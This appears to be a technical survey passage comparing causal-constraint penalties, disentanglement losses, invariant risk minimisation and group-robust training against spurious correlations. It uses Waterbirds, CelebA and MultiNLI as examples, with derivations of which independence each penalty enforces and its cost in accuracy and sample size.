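# Causal-constraint penalties and disentanglement losses against spurious correlations, compared with invariant risk minimisation and group-robust training

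## Shortcuts, groups and worst-group accuracy

Causal-constraint penalties and disentanglement losses are terms that researchers add to a classifier's training objective so that it does not depend on shortcuts. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data through an association that can change later. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) cites neural networks that were meant to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays but relied on metal tokens specific to each hospital. A token has nothing to do with the lungs, but it can show where a scan came from, which helps the prediction as long as pneumonia is more common at some hospitals than at others.

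The property behind a shortcut, here the hospital, is called the spurious attribute. A core feature, such as an opacity in the lung, keeps its relation to the label when the shortcut's association changes. Which features count as spurious depends on the task as well as the data. In bird photographs, the background is spurious if the task is to name the kind of bird. If the task were to classify birds by habitat, the background would be relevant and the bird's appearance would be spurious, as the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out. Most defences start with a person deciding which features count as spurious.

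### The Waterbirds example

The usual test case is a dataset called Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The label is landbird or waterbird, and the background is the spurious attribute. In the training set they put 95% of the waterbirds over water and 95% of the landbirds over land, which gives the following counts, as *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists them:

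| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

Each cell is a group, meaning all examples that share one combination of label and spurious attribute. The 184 landbirds over water and the 56 waterbirds over land are the minority examples, in which the shortcut gives the wrong label. A rule that used only the background would classify 4,555 of the 4,795 training images (95%) correctly but would get every minority example wrong.

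Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss over all examples. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network, ResNet-50, with ERM, it reached 97.3% average accuracy on test images but 60.0% on its worst group. The average can be this high because they weight each group by its share of the training data. Waterbirds over land count for only 1.2% of the average, so misclassifying 40% of them lowers it by less than half a percentage point. The test set splits each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds, so the same errors would lower an unweighted average by more than four points. In another run, Sagawa and colleagues stopped training after a single pass through the data. Average accuracy was still 93.8%, but worst-group accuracy was 6.7%.

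Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy over all groups in the test set:

$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_{g}\; P(\text{prediction} = \text{label} \mid \text{group } g)$$

Worst-group accuracy is noisier than average accuracy because it is measured on one group, often a small one. The Waterbirds test set has 642 waterbirds over land, and Sagawa and colleagues give a standard deviation of 1.9 points for an ERM network with worst-group accuracy near 64%. The standard deviation is 3.7 points on CelebA, a dataset of faces whose rarest test group has only 180 images. A lead of two or three points on CelebA may therefore come from the choice of test images. Labelling errors add some noise too, and *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) notes that Waterbirds contains mislabelled examples.

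### Why average-loss training settles on the shortcut

The low worst-group accuracy is partly due to group size, since 56 images barely move an average over 4,795. But size cannot be the whole explanation, because the network with 60.0% worst-group accuracy had classified every training image correctly, including those 56. It had fitted the minority examples in some way that did not carry over to new ones.

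Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, show how this can happen in a model simple enough to inspect. Their artificial data have one core coordinate, one spurious coordinate that agrees with the label 90% of the time, and about two thousand coordinates of pure noise. The spurious coordinate varies on a scale five times as large as the core one. A linear classifier that separates the classes with the smallest possible weights favours large-scale features because they need only small weights. It therefore uses the spurious coordinate for the 90% of examples where it matches the label and fits the other 10% with the noise coordinates, which are useless on new data.

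The order in which a network learns features also matters. On a dataset of coloured digits, *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023) reports that colour almost entirely determined the network's output during the first two passes through the data. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove a version of this for a two-layer network. In their data, the label is the exclusive-or of two coordinates, and a third coordinate, the shortcut, agrees with the label on most examples. The network's weight on the shortcut grows exponentially. Once the network classifies the majority of examples, where the shortcut agrees with the label, with a wide margin, they produce little loss, learning slows, and the exclusive-or stays suppressed. This happens even when there is enough data to learn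 the exclusive-or if the shortcut were absent. The proof requires the minority share to shrink towards zero as the number of coordinates grows. For a fixed share, LaBonte and Muthukumar have only preliminary evidence, which suggests that the network eventually learns the core feature while keeping the shortcut.

Evidence from larger networks is more encouraging. Kirichenko and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on a version of Waterbirds and got 73.8% worst-group accuracy, which rose to 93.7% when they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey. With no minority examples in training, the two figures were 38.4% and 94%. The network had learned to recognise the birds but gave the background too much weight in its final layer, so a defence has less to repair than if ordinary training had failed to learn the core feature. These networks had already trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection,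 and may have learned the bird features there. In tests on composite images without such pretraining, the core feature was still recoverable in most cases, but not when a very simple shortcut agreed perfectly with the label and the core feature was hard to learn.

### Other datasets, and environments

Waterbirds is small and artificial, so researchers usually report results on other data too. CelebA consists of celebrity photographs. The label is blond or dark hair, the spurious attribute is gender, and 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. In MultiNLI, the label is whether the second sentence of a pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, and the spurious attribute is a negation word such as "never" in the second sentence. About three quarters of the training pairs with a negation are contradictions, and only 1,521 of 206,175 pairs combine a negation with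 entailment. CivilComments consists of online comments labelled toxic or not toxic, and the spurious attribute is whether a comment mentions a demographic identity, such as a religion. Colored MNIST consists of handwritten digits whose colour agrees with the label more often than their shape does, because its makers flipped a quarter of the labels at random.

An environment is a part of the training data, such as the data from one hospital, in which the shortcut may be stronger or weaker than in other parts. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a data source with its own joint distribution of inputs and labels, such as formal book reviews or informal tweets. An environment normally contains several groups. However, *Moment Alignment* (2025) treats the two Waterbirds backgrounds as the environments. Environment labels are then attribute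 labels, and they give a method said to need only environment labels more help than hospital names would.

### How label and attribute become correlated

A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. Grunenwald and colleagues distinguish three ways a causal graph can link a label to a spurious attribute.

A label and a spurious feature may be correlated because one causes the other. In Waterbirds, the dataset's makers chose each background based on the label, so the causal arrow runs from label to background. A common cause, or confounder, may instead influence both. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* models the same problem in nature this way, with a bird's characteristics determining both where it lives and whether it counts as a waterbird. Finally, the correlation may arise from selection, meaning which examples enter the dataset.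 If a website kept bird photographs only when they showed a waterbird or a lake, every landbird in its collection would be at a lake, regardless of where landbirds are found elsewhere.

The pictures could look alike in all three cases, so we can't tell from the pixels which graph is right. The graph is an assumption about how the data were generated, and how well a causal-constraint penalty works depends on how accurate that assumption is.

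The graph implies an independence condition. Two variables are independent if knowing one does not help to guess the other. They are conditionally independent given a third variable if this holds among cases that share the third variable's value. On the Waterbirds training set, a perfect classifier predicts "waterbird" for 85% of the images with a water background and 1.6% of those with a land background, so its predictions are not independent of the background. But it predicts "waterbird" for every waterbird and no landbird, whatever the background, so its predictions are conditionally independent of the background given the label. A penalty that enforced plain independence would therefore raise this classifier's loss. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, work out which of the two conditions follows from which graph.

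Penalising a violation requires measuring its size. Veitch and colleagues use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two distributions, such as the model's scores for waterbirds over water and its scores for waterbirds over land. MMD compares the averages of many functions of the scores, such as their squares, and takes the largest difference that any function in a chosen family produces. A formula called a kernel defines the family, and with a suitable kernel the distance is zero only when the two distributions are equal. Training estimates MMD on small batches, and a random batch of 128 Waterbirds images contains one or two waterbirds over land on average. Unless the batches oversample rare groups, the estimate is rough for comparisons involving those groups, which matter most.

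### The penalised objective and the methods it competes with

Methods that use a penalty share one form:

$$\text{total loss} = \text{classification loss} + \lambda \times \text{penalty}$$

The penalty weight $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts relative to the average training loss. When $\lambda$ is zero, the objective is ERM. When it is very large, the network can satisfy an independence condition by giving every image the same score, which makes it useless as a classifier. Useful values lie in between and can differ by orders of magnitude across datasets. *Moment Alignment* reports that the best weight for Fishr, a penalty on differences between environments in the gradients of the loss, is 100 on Waterbirds, 10 on CelebA and 10,000 on MultiNLI.

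The main families are these:

- Causal-constraint penalties punish violations of an independence that the assumed causal graph implies.
- Disentanglement losses push task information and shortcut information into separate parts of the network's internal representation, or remove the shortcut information.
- Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) trains for a representation on which one classifier is optimal in every environment; its practical version, IRMv1, does so through a gradient penalty.
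- Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the loss of the worst training group in place of the average.
- Reweighting gives examples different weights, or samples them at different rates, so that label and spurious attribute become uncorrelated.
- Last-layer retraining, or deep feature reweighting (DFR), keeps an ordinary network's features and refits only the final layer on group-balanced data.

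### Which labels a method needs

These families need different information, and a comparison that ignores this is easy to misread. The most demanding requirement is an attribute label on every training example. Because each example already has a class label, adding an attribute label also gives its group. The April 2026 *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* defines a group as a pair of class and attribute labels, and all but one of the correction methods it compares need these pairs. Group DRO needs them, and so does a causal-constraint penalty in its basic form, which uses them to determine which scores to group together.

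Environment labels are often easier to obtain, since a hospital knows which scans are its own. IRM can use these labels without anyone having to identify the shortcut, but Grunenwald and colleagues stress that the shortcut's association with the target label must vary between environments.

Some methods train without group labels and use them only on a validation set, the held-out data on which researchers choose settings such as $\lambda$. *Just Train Twice* (2021) is the standard example. It trains an ERM network, then trains again with more weight on the examples that the first network got wrong. Last-layer retraining also needs group labels on a small held-out set, but it uses them to fit the final layer. Very few methods use no group labels at any stage. Holstege and colleagues propose one that rescales a network's features to equal variance and removes the correlations between them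 before fitting a linear classifier.

Group labels are very useful on Waterbirds even when only the validation set has them. That set has 133 waterbirds over land, more than twice as many as the training set. A validation set of the same size drawn at random from the training distribution would have about 14. Sagawa and colleagues balanced the set to compare methods under stable settings, and they warn that tuning would probably be harder and noisier with a skewed one.

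## Theory of causal constraints: which independence to penalise

A classifier that ignores a spurious attribute should give the same output when only that attribute changes. Veitch and colleagues turn this idea into a definition, counterfactual invariance. Let $X$ be the input, $Y$ the label and $V$ the spurious attribute. Let $X(v)$ be the input that would have resulted if someone had set the attribute to $v$ and left everything else alone. A predictor $f$ is counterfactually invariant to $V$ if

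$$f(X(v)) = f(X(v')) \quad \text{for all values } v, v'$$

apart from cases that have probability zero.

Testers can sometimes check this directly, for instance by changing "Mexican" to "Indian" in a restaurant review and seeing whether the sentiment score changes. But a training set contains only one version of each review. Veitch and colleagues therefore look for an independence condition that every counterfactually invariant predictor must satisfy in observed data, and penalise violations of it.

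### From the graph to the independence

The derivation divides the input into parts by their causal relationships, with one part containing everything that the attribute does not influence. For an attribute with discrete values, Veitch and colleagues prove that a predictor is counterfactually invariant exactly when it uses only this part. Any independence between this part and the attribute must therefore also hold between an invariant predictor's output and the attribute. Which independence holds depends on whether the label causes the input or the input causes the label.

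Film reviews are an anti-causal task, meaning that the label causes the input. A reviewer settles on a star rating and then writes text to explain it. The spurious attribute is the film's genre, which also shapes the text. Genre and rating may be correlated because, for example, fans of romantic comedies rate all films more generously than fans of horror do. Praise is then more common in reviews of romantic comedies, but only because high ratings are more common there. Among reviews with the same rating, praise and genre are unrelated. A counterfactually invariant predictor must therefore satisfy $f(X) \perp V \mid Y$, that is, its output must be independent of the attribute given the label.

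Predicting whether customers will vote a product review helpful is a problem in the causal direction, because they read the text before they vote. Let the attribute $V$ be the review's sentiment. Suppose that books attract positive reviews and that people who buy books vote "helpful" more readily. The type of product then confounds sentiment and helpfulness, so sentiment predicts helpfulness. How well a review is written also affects the votes, but is unrelated to the type of product. The predictor should therefore satisfy plain independence, $f(X) \perp V$.

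Conditioning on the label would be a mistake here. Suppose, as a toy case, that half of all reviews are well written and, independently, half are about books. Book reviews are always positive, other reviews are always negative, and customers vote "helpful" whenever a review is well written or about a book. A predictor that uses only writing quality predicts "helpful" for half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones, so it satisfies plain independence. Among the reviews voted helpful, however, it predicts "helpful" for half of the positive ones and all of the negative ones, because a negative review gets that vote only if it is well written. A conditional penalty would therefore penalise this predictor even though it ignores sentiment.

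In causal-direction data, the correlation can also come from selection, for example if a site keeps only some combinations of sentiment and votes. Conditional independence is then the right requirement, provided the association is what Veitch and colleagues call purely spurious, meaning that once we know the attribute and the part of the input it doesn't affect, the rest of the input gives no more information about the label.

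| How the data arose | Independence of an invariant predictor | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Label causes input | $f(X) \perp V \mid Y$ | conditional |
| Input causes label, with a confounder and no selection | $f(X) \perp V$ | marginal |
| Input causes label, with selection, no confounder and a purely spurious association | $f(X) \perp V \mid Y$ | conditional |

For a binary label and attribute, the two penalties are

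$$\text{marginal} = \text{MMD}\big(P(f(X) \mid V{=}0),\; P(f(X) \mid V{=}1)\big)$$

$$\text{conditional} = \sum_{y \in \{0,1\}} \text{MMD}\big(P(f(X) \mid V{=}0, Y{=}y),\; P(f(X) \mid V{=}1, Y{=}y)\big)$$

Fairness researchers call the marginal condition demographic parity and the conditional one equalised odds. The two are generally incompatible when label and attribute are correlated, so a developer has to choose between them.

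The conditional penalty is directly linked to worst-group accuracy because, when it is zero, a class has the same accuracy under both values of the attribute. Waterbirds over land, for example, are classified as accurately as waterbirds over water. But the penalty can be zero whether both accuracies are 60% or 95%, and only the classification loss favours the higher accuracy. A zero marginal penalty does not guarantee equal accuracy within a class. In the toy case, the predictor that looks only at the writing is counterfactually invariant, but it is right on every helpful negative review and only half of the helpful positive ones, so its worst-group accuracy is 50%. Worst-group accuracy is therefore a fairer test of penalties on anti-causal data than on confounded causal-direction data.

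### What invariance guarantees on new data

Veitch and colleagues prove that the counterfactually invariant predictor with the lowest training risk (expected loss) also has the lowest test risk among all such predictors. The result requires the test data to follow the same causal graph and have the same proportion of each label as the training data, along with the further conditions below. The confounder or the selection rule may change, and with it the correlation between label and attribute.

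The proof for anti-causal data uses Bayes' rule. The best invariant predictor outputs the probability of the label given the unaffected part of the input, which depends on how common each label is and how the unaffected part is distributed within each label. Neither changes, so the best predictor stays the same.

Causal-direction data must meet two further conditions. The association must be purely spurious, and any confounder's effect on the label must add to the effect of the unaffected part, without interacting with it. The toy reviews break the second condition because good writing affects the votes on other reviews but not on book reviews. If books became rarer, writing would matter more on average, and a predictor fitted to the old mix would be out of date.

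The guarantee holds only among invariant predictors. Suppose the input has a single feature, which is present only when label and attribute both equal 1. Its presence proves that the label is 1, whatever the correlation between label and attribute in the test data. But the attribute influences the feature, so an invariant predictor has to ignore the feature and output a constant. Veitch and colleagues use this case to show that the best invariant predictor need not have the lowest worst-case risk of all predictors. It does when the association between label and attribute is purely spurious, the features that both influence add no information, and no attribute value occurs with only one label.

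### Four kinds of attribute

Real data often contain several spurious attributes, and a label may cause one of them outright, which the graphs above leave out. Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process Is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, extend the analysis to both cases. In their main graph the core features are the only causes of the label, and core features and attributes together produce the input. They then sort attributes by their relation to the label:

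| Attribute | Relation to the label | Example | Core features are independent of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | none | slide staining at different hospitals, in tumour detection | with or without conditioning on the label |
| Causal | the label influences the attribute | background in Waterbirds, negation words in MultiNLI | given the label |
| Confounded | a common cause influences both | demographic mentions in CivilComments | without conditioning on the label |
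| Selected | both affect which examples enter the data | a website that keeps only photographs with a waterbird or a lake | given the label |

They prove that a predictor must satisfy these independences for its risk to stay constant when the link between the attribute and the label changes. Suppose the core features satisfy one of them and a predictor does not. Then the predictor's output must depend on the attribute in a way the core features don't explain. If two datasets have the same core features and labels but different links between label and attribute, the part of the loss that comes from the core features is the same in both. The risk still differs because the part that comes from the attribute changes.

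No independence in the last column of the table is valid for all four kinds of attribute. Independence conditional on the label is wrong only for confounded attributes, while unconditional independence is wrong only for causal and selected ones. Kaur and colleagues conclude that any method that enforces one fixed independence will fail to keep its predictor's risk constant on some dataset. This holds even with a single attribute.

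The theorem assumes that the core features cause the label. In an appendix, Kaur and colleagues reverse that arrow and show that a confounded attribute then also requires conditioning on the label, which agrees with what Veitch and colleagues derive for film reviews. Conditioning on the label is then valid for all four kinds, so a developer who is confident that the task is anti-causal can use the conditional penalty without knowing how the correlation arose.

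### Sorting existing methods by the independence they enforce

The theorem helps to explain why methods built for several environments do well on some datasets and badly on others. Each of these methods enforces a fixed independence, with the environment in the place of the attribute. Kaur and colleagues sort them as follows, where "representation" means the network's internal features:

| Independence enforced | Methods | What training equalises |
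|---|---|---|
| representation and environment | MMD, DANN, CORAL | the features' distribution in each environment |
| label and environment, given the representation | IRM, VREx | the relation between features and label, or the loss, in each environment |
| representation and environment, given the label | C-MMD, CDANN | the features' distribution within each class |

The domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) trains a second classifier to predict the environment from the representation and trains the representation to make that classifier fail, so it uses no explicit distance. CORAL matches feature covariances across environments, and VREx penalises differences in loss between environments. C-MMD and CDANN apply MMD and DANN within each class.

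The MMD penalty enforces a valid independence when the environments are two hospitals that stain slides differently but have the same share of tumours. It is wrong when the environments are the two Waterbirds backgrounds, because the background depends on the label. The distance can be identical in both cases, so a result for "the MMD penalty" means little unless we know which distributions it compared and how the data arose.

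Causally Adaptive Constraint Minimization (CACM), the method that Kaur and colleagues propose, chooses which independence constraint to apply to each dataset. The user either states which of the four kinds each attribute belongs to or supplies a full causal graph. Given a graph, CACM checks whether it implies that the core features are independent of each observed variable. If they are not independent of a variable, CACM looks for a set of other variables, possibly including the label, that makes them independent when conditioned on. Training then adds an MMD penalty for each attribute, and each penalty can have its own weight. With a single binary attribute and one environment, this amounts to choosing between the marginal and conditional penalties above.

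With several environments there is a complication, since the core features themselves may differ between them. One hospital may treat more women than another, or one set of photographs may show different objects. Then only the independences that also condition on the environment remain valid. For a causal attribute, CACM compares examples that share both label and environment:

$$\text{penalty} = \sum_{e} \sum_{y} \sum_{i<j} \text{MMD}\big(P(\phi(X) \mid V{=}v_i, Y{=}y, E{=}e),\; P(\phi(X) \mid V{=}v_j, Y{=}y, E{=}e)\big)$$

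Here $\phi(X)$ is the representation and $E$ is the environment. Extra conditioning is safer, but it splits the data into small groups. With five classes, five attribute values and two environments, the sum has 100 terms, and every batch must contain examples for each term.

### Why a zero penalty does not prove invariance

Both groups of researchers stress that their constraints are necessary but not sufficient. One reason is that a classifier can satisfy an independence over a whole distribution without being counterfactually invariant on single examples. For example, a film-review classifier might give high scores to long reviews of comedies and short reviews of romances. If half of the reviews at every star rating are long, whatever the genre, the scores at each rating have the same distribution in both genres and the conditional penalty is zero. Yet changing a review's genre but not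 its length would flip its score. The penalty does not exclude such a classifier, though the classification loss makes it unlikely because its scores are unrelated to the rating.

The output can also look independent of an attribute that in fact affects it if the graph leaves out a common cause of the attribute and the input, or if some values of the attribute never occur in training. Veitch and colleagues regard this as a basic limit of data collected without intervention. Researchers who can edit inputs or generate altered versions can avoid the problem by penalising changes in the output directly, but realistic altered examples are hard to obtain for many kinds of data.

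### What an unweighted penalty costs

Even a perfect Waterbirds classifier violates plain independence, and a small calculation shows how much accuracy a penalty on that violation can cost. Take 1,000 training examples with balanced labels and an attribute that agrees with the label 90% of the time:

| | $V = 1$ | $V = 0$ |
|---|---|---|
| $Y = 1$ | 450 | 50 |
| $Y = 0$ | 50 | 450 |

A perfect predictor outputs 1 for 90% of the examples with $V=1$ and for 10% of those with $V=0$, so a marginal penalty measures a gap of 0.8 between its average outputs for the two groups.

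To remove the gap, the predictor has to output 1 at the same rate $r$ for both attribute values. The correct rate for $V=1$ is 0.9, so the predictor must misclassify at least a fraction $0.9-r$ of those examples. The correct rate for $V=0$ is 0.1, so it must misclassify at least $r-0.1$ of those. These fractions sum to 0.8 for any $r$ between 0.1 and 0.9, so the average error is at least 40% and full independence limits training accuracy to 60%.

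A predictor can reach that cap only by using the attribute. If its only input is a core feature that determines the label, its outputs can be independent of the attribute only if they don't depend on that feature either, which leaves 50% accuracy. To reach 60%, it must misclassify some majority examples, and it needs the attribute to identify them. At $r=0.5$, for example, it is right on all 100 minority examples and on five ninths of the majority. A strong marginal penalty on such data can therefore make a network more sensitive to the attribute, and Veitch and colleagues observed this in one of their anti-causal experiments.

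The conditional penalty avoids this conflict, but it splits the data by label, which makes estimates from small batches even noisier. In *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, Makar, Packer and colleagues (2022) looked for a penalty that is valid without this split.

### The weighted penalty, step by step

Their graph is anti-causal. The label $Y$ produces a core feature $X^*$, and $X^*$ and the attribute $V$ together produce the input. Label and attribute are correlated through some third variable, and neither causes the other. (Waterbirds does not fit the last condition, but the weights below require only that inputs within each group look the same in training and test data.) Makar and colleagues make two further assumptions:

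- The input determines the core feature exactly, so no attribute value ever hides it.
- There is overlap, meaning that every combination of label and attribute that would occur if the two were independent also occurs in the training data.

Makar and colleagues want a predictor whose risk is the same across a family of distributions that covers every possible link between label and attribute while keeping the share of each label fixed. This family includes the unconfounded distribution, in which label and attribute are independent. There the attribute carries no information about the label, so the best predictor uses only the core feature. They prove that this predictor is also the best of those with constant risk across the family. The problem is therefore to learn a predictor that does well on unconfounded data when only confounded data are available.

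Weights close that gap. Each training example gets

$$u(y,v) = \frac{P(Y{=}y)\,P(V{=}v)}{P(Y{=}y,\,V{=}v)}$$

which is the share its group would have under independence, divided by the share it actually has. In the example above, majority examples get $0.25/0.45 = 0.556$ and minority examples get $0.25/0.05 = 5$. Each of the four groups then has a total weight of 250. A perfect predictor outputs 1 for half of the weighted examples under either attribute value, so the gap of 0.8 disappears.

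Training minimises

$$\sum_i u_i\, \ell\big(h(\phi(x_i)), y_i\big) + \lambda \cdot \text{MMD}^2\big(P^u_{\phi \mid V=0},\; P^u_{\phi \mid V=1}\big)$$

where $\phi$ is the representation, $h$ the final classifier, $\ell$ the logistic loss and $P^u$ the weighted distribution. Both terms need the weights. If the penalty has none, it pushes against the core feature in the way the calculation showed. Makar and colleagues prove a version of this for linear classifiers: on correlated data, the best predictor with constant risk has an unweighted MMD above zero, so a penalty strong enough to force the MMD below that value excludes the predictor that training is supposed to find.

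The weights themselves have a cost, because a few heavy examples make estimates noisier. A standard measure of the loss is the effective sample size, roughly the number of equally weighted examples that would give the same precision:

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i u_i\right)^2}{\sum_i u_i^2} = \frac{1000^2}{900 \times 0.556^2 + 100 \times 5^2} \approx 360$$

So the 1,000 examples have an effective sample size of about 360. With balanced labels and attributes and an agreement rate of $p$, the effective sample size is a fraction $4p(1-p)$ of the actual size, which is 36% at 90% agreement, 19% at 95% and 4% at 99%. The Waterbirds training set has 4,795 images and an effective sample size of about 1,190, or 25%. Each of its 56 images of waterbirds over land gets a weight of 14.7, and together they carry 17% of the total weight.

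The shortage of minority examples that makes the conditional penalty unstable also affects the weighted penalty. The weighted penalty compares two large pools rather than four groups, but a few minority examples have a great deal of influence within each pool. If these examples are unusual, or some are mislabelled, they distort both terms of the objective.

### What the bounds establish

Reweighting alone would remove the dependence on the shortcut if data were unlimited. Makar and colleagues add the penalty because data are limited, and they split the possible error into two parts in their theory.

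The structural risk gap is the difference between the risk on a test distribution and the risk on the unconfounded one. If the MMD between the representations for the two attribute values is at most $\tau$ on the unconfounded distribution, then

$$R_{\text{test}}(f) < R_{\text{unconfounded}}(f) + 2\tau$$

The two distributions contain the same four groups in different proportions. The risk can differ between them only if, within a class, the loss is higher for one attribute value than for the other. A small MMD limits that difference if the loss belongs to the family of functions that the MMD compares. The proof also requires the representation to determine the label exactly. Colored MNIST fails this condition because its labels are randomly flipped, and so does any medical dataset in which the diagnosis is sometimes wrong. $\tau$ refers to the true MMD, and Makar and colleagues warn that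 the MMD measured on the training data tends to be too low, because a network can overfit the penalty as well as the labels.

The learning gap is the difference between the risk on the unconfounded distribution and the weighted average loss on the training sample. The analysis covers linear classifiers whose weight vector has length at most $A$. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the average inputs for the two attribute values on unconfounded data. An MMD of at most $\tau$ limits the classifier's weight along $\Delta$ to $\tau/\lVert\Delta\rVert$. If the attribute is an image's background, this limits how much the classifier can respond to the average difference between the two backgrounds.

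That restriction leaves less room for overfitting. Makar and colleagues measure the room by Rademacher complexity, which is how well a family of functions can fit labels assigned by coin flips. Let $B_\perp$ bound the size of the inputs along $\Delta$ and $B_\parallel$ bound their size in all other directions. For $n$ unconfounded examples, the upper bounds are

$$\frac{A\sqrt{B_\parallel^2 + B_\perp^2}}{\sqrt n} \;\text{ without the penalty,} \qquad \frac{A B_\parallel + \tau B_\perp / \lVert\Delta\rVert}{\sqrt n} \;\text{ with it.}$$

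If the background dominates the image, with $A=1$, $B_\parallel = 5$ and $B_\perp = 12$, the numerator is 13 without the penalty and 5 with a perfectly enforced one ($\tau = 0$). Both bounds shrink as $1/\sqrt n$, so the penalised classifier reaches the same bound with 15% of the examples. If the background is faint, with the values 12 and 5 swapped, it needs 85%. The penalty should therefore help most when the attribute is visually prominent and data are scarce. These figures compare upper bounds, so the actual saving may be larger or smaller, but it cannot be negative, because the penalty only removes functions from the family. The penalty also keeps the best predictor with constant risk, which has an MMD of zero on unconfounded data. Makar and colleagues expect similar results for neural networks but do not prove them.

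On correlated data the bound loosens as the largest weight and the average squared weight grow. In the example these are 5 and 2.78. Dividing the sample size by 2.78 leaves 36% of it, as before. If the theory is right, the weighted penalty should outperform plain reweighting most on small datasets, and by less as the dataset grows.

### Testing the assumptions

A penalty on one labelled attribute, such as the hospital, may not remove a second shortcut that nobody has recorded, such as the type of scanner. Makar and colleagues suggest looking for candidate attributes with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an output, but they concede that the final choice requires knowledge of the field. Their method also handles only one binary attribute. An attribute with $m$ values would need $m(m-1)/2$ pairwise comparisons or a different measure of dependence.

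Even when the attribute is named correctly, a conditional penalty can remove core features if they differ between the attribute's values for some other reason. Suppose one hospital receives the severe pneumonia cases. Signs of severity are then more common there even among patients with pneumonia, so a conditional penalty on the hospital would push the network to discard those signs. The main limitation that Veitch and colleagues list is that the penalty removes more information than it should when the attribute and the part of the input unaffected by the attribute share a common cause.

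Statistical tests can show whether an attribute is correlated with the label, but determining from data alone whether the attribute is causal, confounded or selected requires strong conditions. Kaur and colleagues give a procedure that works if every attribute has been recorded, all the correlated ones are of the same type, and the core features do not differ between environments. If label and environment are independent given the attributes, the type is selected. If they are not, but input and environment are independent given the attributes and the label, the type is causal. Otherwise it is confounded. When the conditions do not hold, a person has to decide the type.

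Analysts can reasonably disagree about which penalty suits a dataset. In a set of satellite images labelled by land use, certain regions are over-represented for certain labels because their images were easier to collect. Kaur and colleagues call the region a confounded attribute, arguing that nobody chose images by their label. Another analyst might see over-representation as a form of selection and, with the same graph, would choose the other penalty. MultiNLI is an easier case because two different descriptions of it both lead to the conditional penalty. Veitch and colleagues treat the task as anti-causal because annotators wrote each sentence to fit a given label, while Kaur and colleagues say that the label causes the negation words.

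Overlap is the one assumption we can check by counting the examples in each group. If the training data contain no waterbirds over land, the weight for that group requires division by zero, and the conditional penalty has nothing to compare with the waterbirds over water. We can still compute the unweighted marginal penalty, but it is the wrong one for this dataset. Even when every group has a few members, usable information falls quickly as agreement approaches 100%. By the formula $4p(1-p)$, 10,000 balanced examples at 99% agreement are equivalent to about 400.

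## Theory of disentanglement losses: what they separate and what they cannot

A causal-constraint penalty compares a network's outputs or features across values of the spurious attribute. Disentanglement methods usually instead reserve part of the representation for the attribute and train the network to keep the attribute out of the rest.

### The split representation

Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, describe a version for two binary labels. In one of their datasets, the task label is whether a chest X-ray shows fluid around the lungs, and the attribute is the patient's sex. An encoder, the network that turns an image into a short list of numbers, outputs two codes, $z_1$ and $z_2$. One linear classifier, $C_1$, predicts the label $Y$ from $z_1$, and another, $C_2$, predicts the attribute $V$ from $z_2$. Training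 minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\ell\big(C_1(z_1), Y\big) + \ell\big(C_2(z_2), V\big)\Big] + \lambda\, D(z_1, z_2)$$

where $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss and $D$ measures statistical dependence between the codes. After training, the diagnosis uses only $z_1$.

The second classifier ensures that $z_2$ contains the attribute, but does not keep the attribute out of $z_1$, where the attribute would lower the task loss as it does in ERM. The penalty $D$ is meant to prevent this, because two codes that both contain the attribute are dependent. The second classifier also needs attribute labels, so in its basic form the method has the same label requirements as group DRO.

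### Distance correlation and mutual information

Distance correlation is high when images that are far apart in $z_1$ also tend to be far apart in $z_2$. For a batch of $N$ images, the calculation runs as follows:

1. Compute the distance between the $z_1$ codes of every pair of images, which gives an $N \times N$ table.
2. Subtract from each entry the mean of its row and the mean of its column, then add the mean of the whole table. Call the result $A$.
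3. Do the same for $z_2$ to get $B$.
4. Multiply the tables entry by entry, average the products and take the square root. This is the distance covariance.
5. Divide by the value that each code gives when compared with itself.

$$\text{dCov}(z_1,z_2) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}B_{ij}}, \qquad D_{\text{dCor}} = \frac{\text{dCov}(z_1,z_2)}{\sqrt{\text{dCov}(z_1,z_1)\,\text{dCov}(z_2,z_2)}}$$

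For full distributions, distance correlation is zero only if the codes are independent, so it also detects dependence that an ordinary correlation coefficient would miss. The division in the last step prevents the encoder from lowering the penalty just by shrinking the codes.

Mutual information measures how much one code reveals about the other. It compares the actual pairs of codes with pairs that someone has matched at random. Calculating it directly is hard for continuous codes, so researchers often use an estimator called MINE, from *MINE* (2018), which trains an additional network $T$ to score pairs:

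$$I(z_1; z_2) \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{real pairs}}\big[T\big] - \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{random pairs}}\big[e^{T}\big]$$

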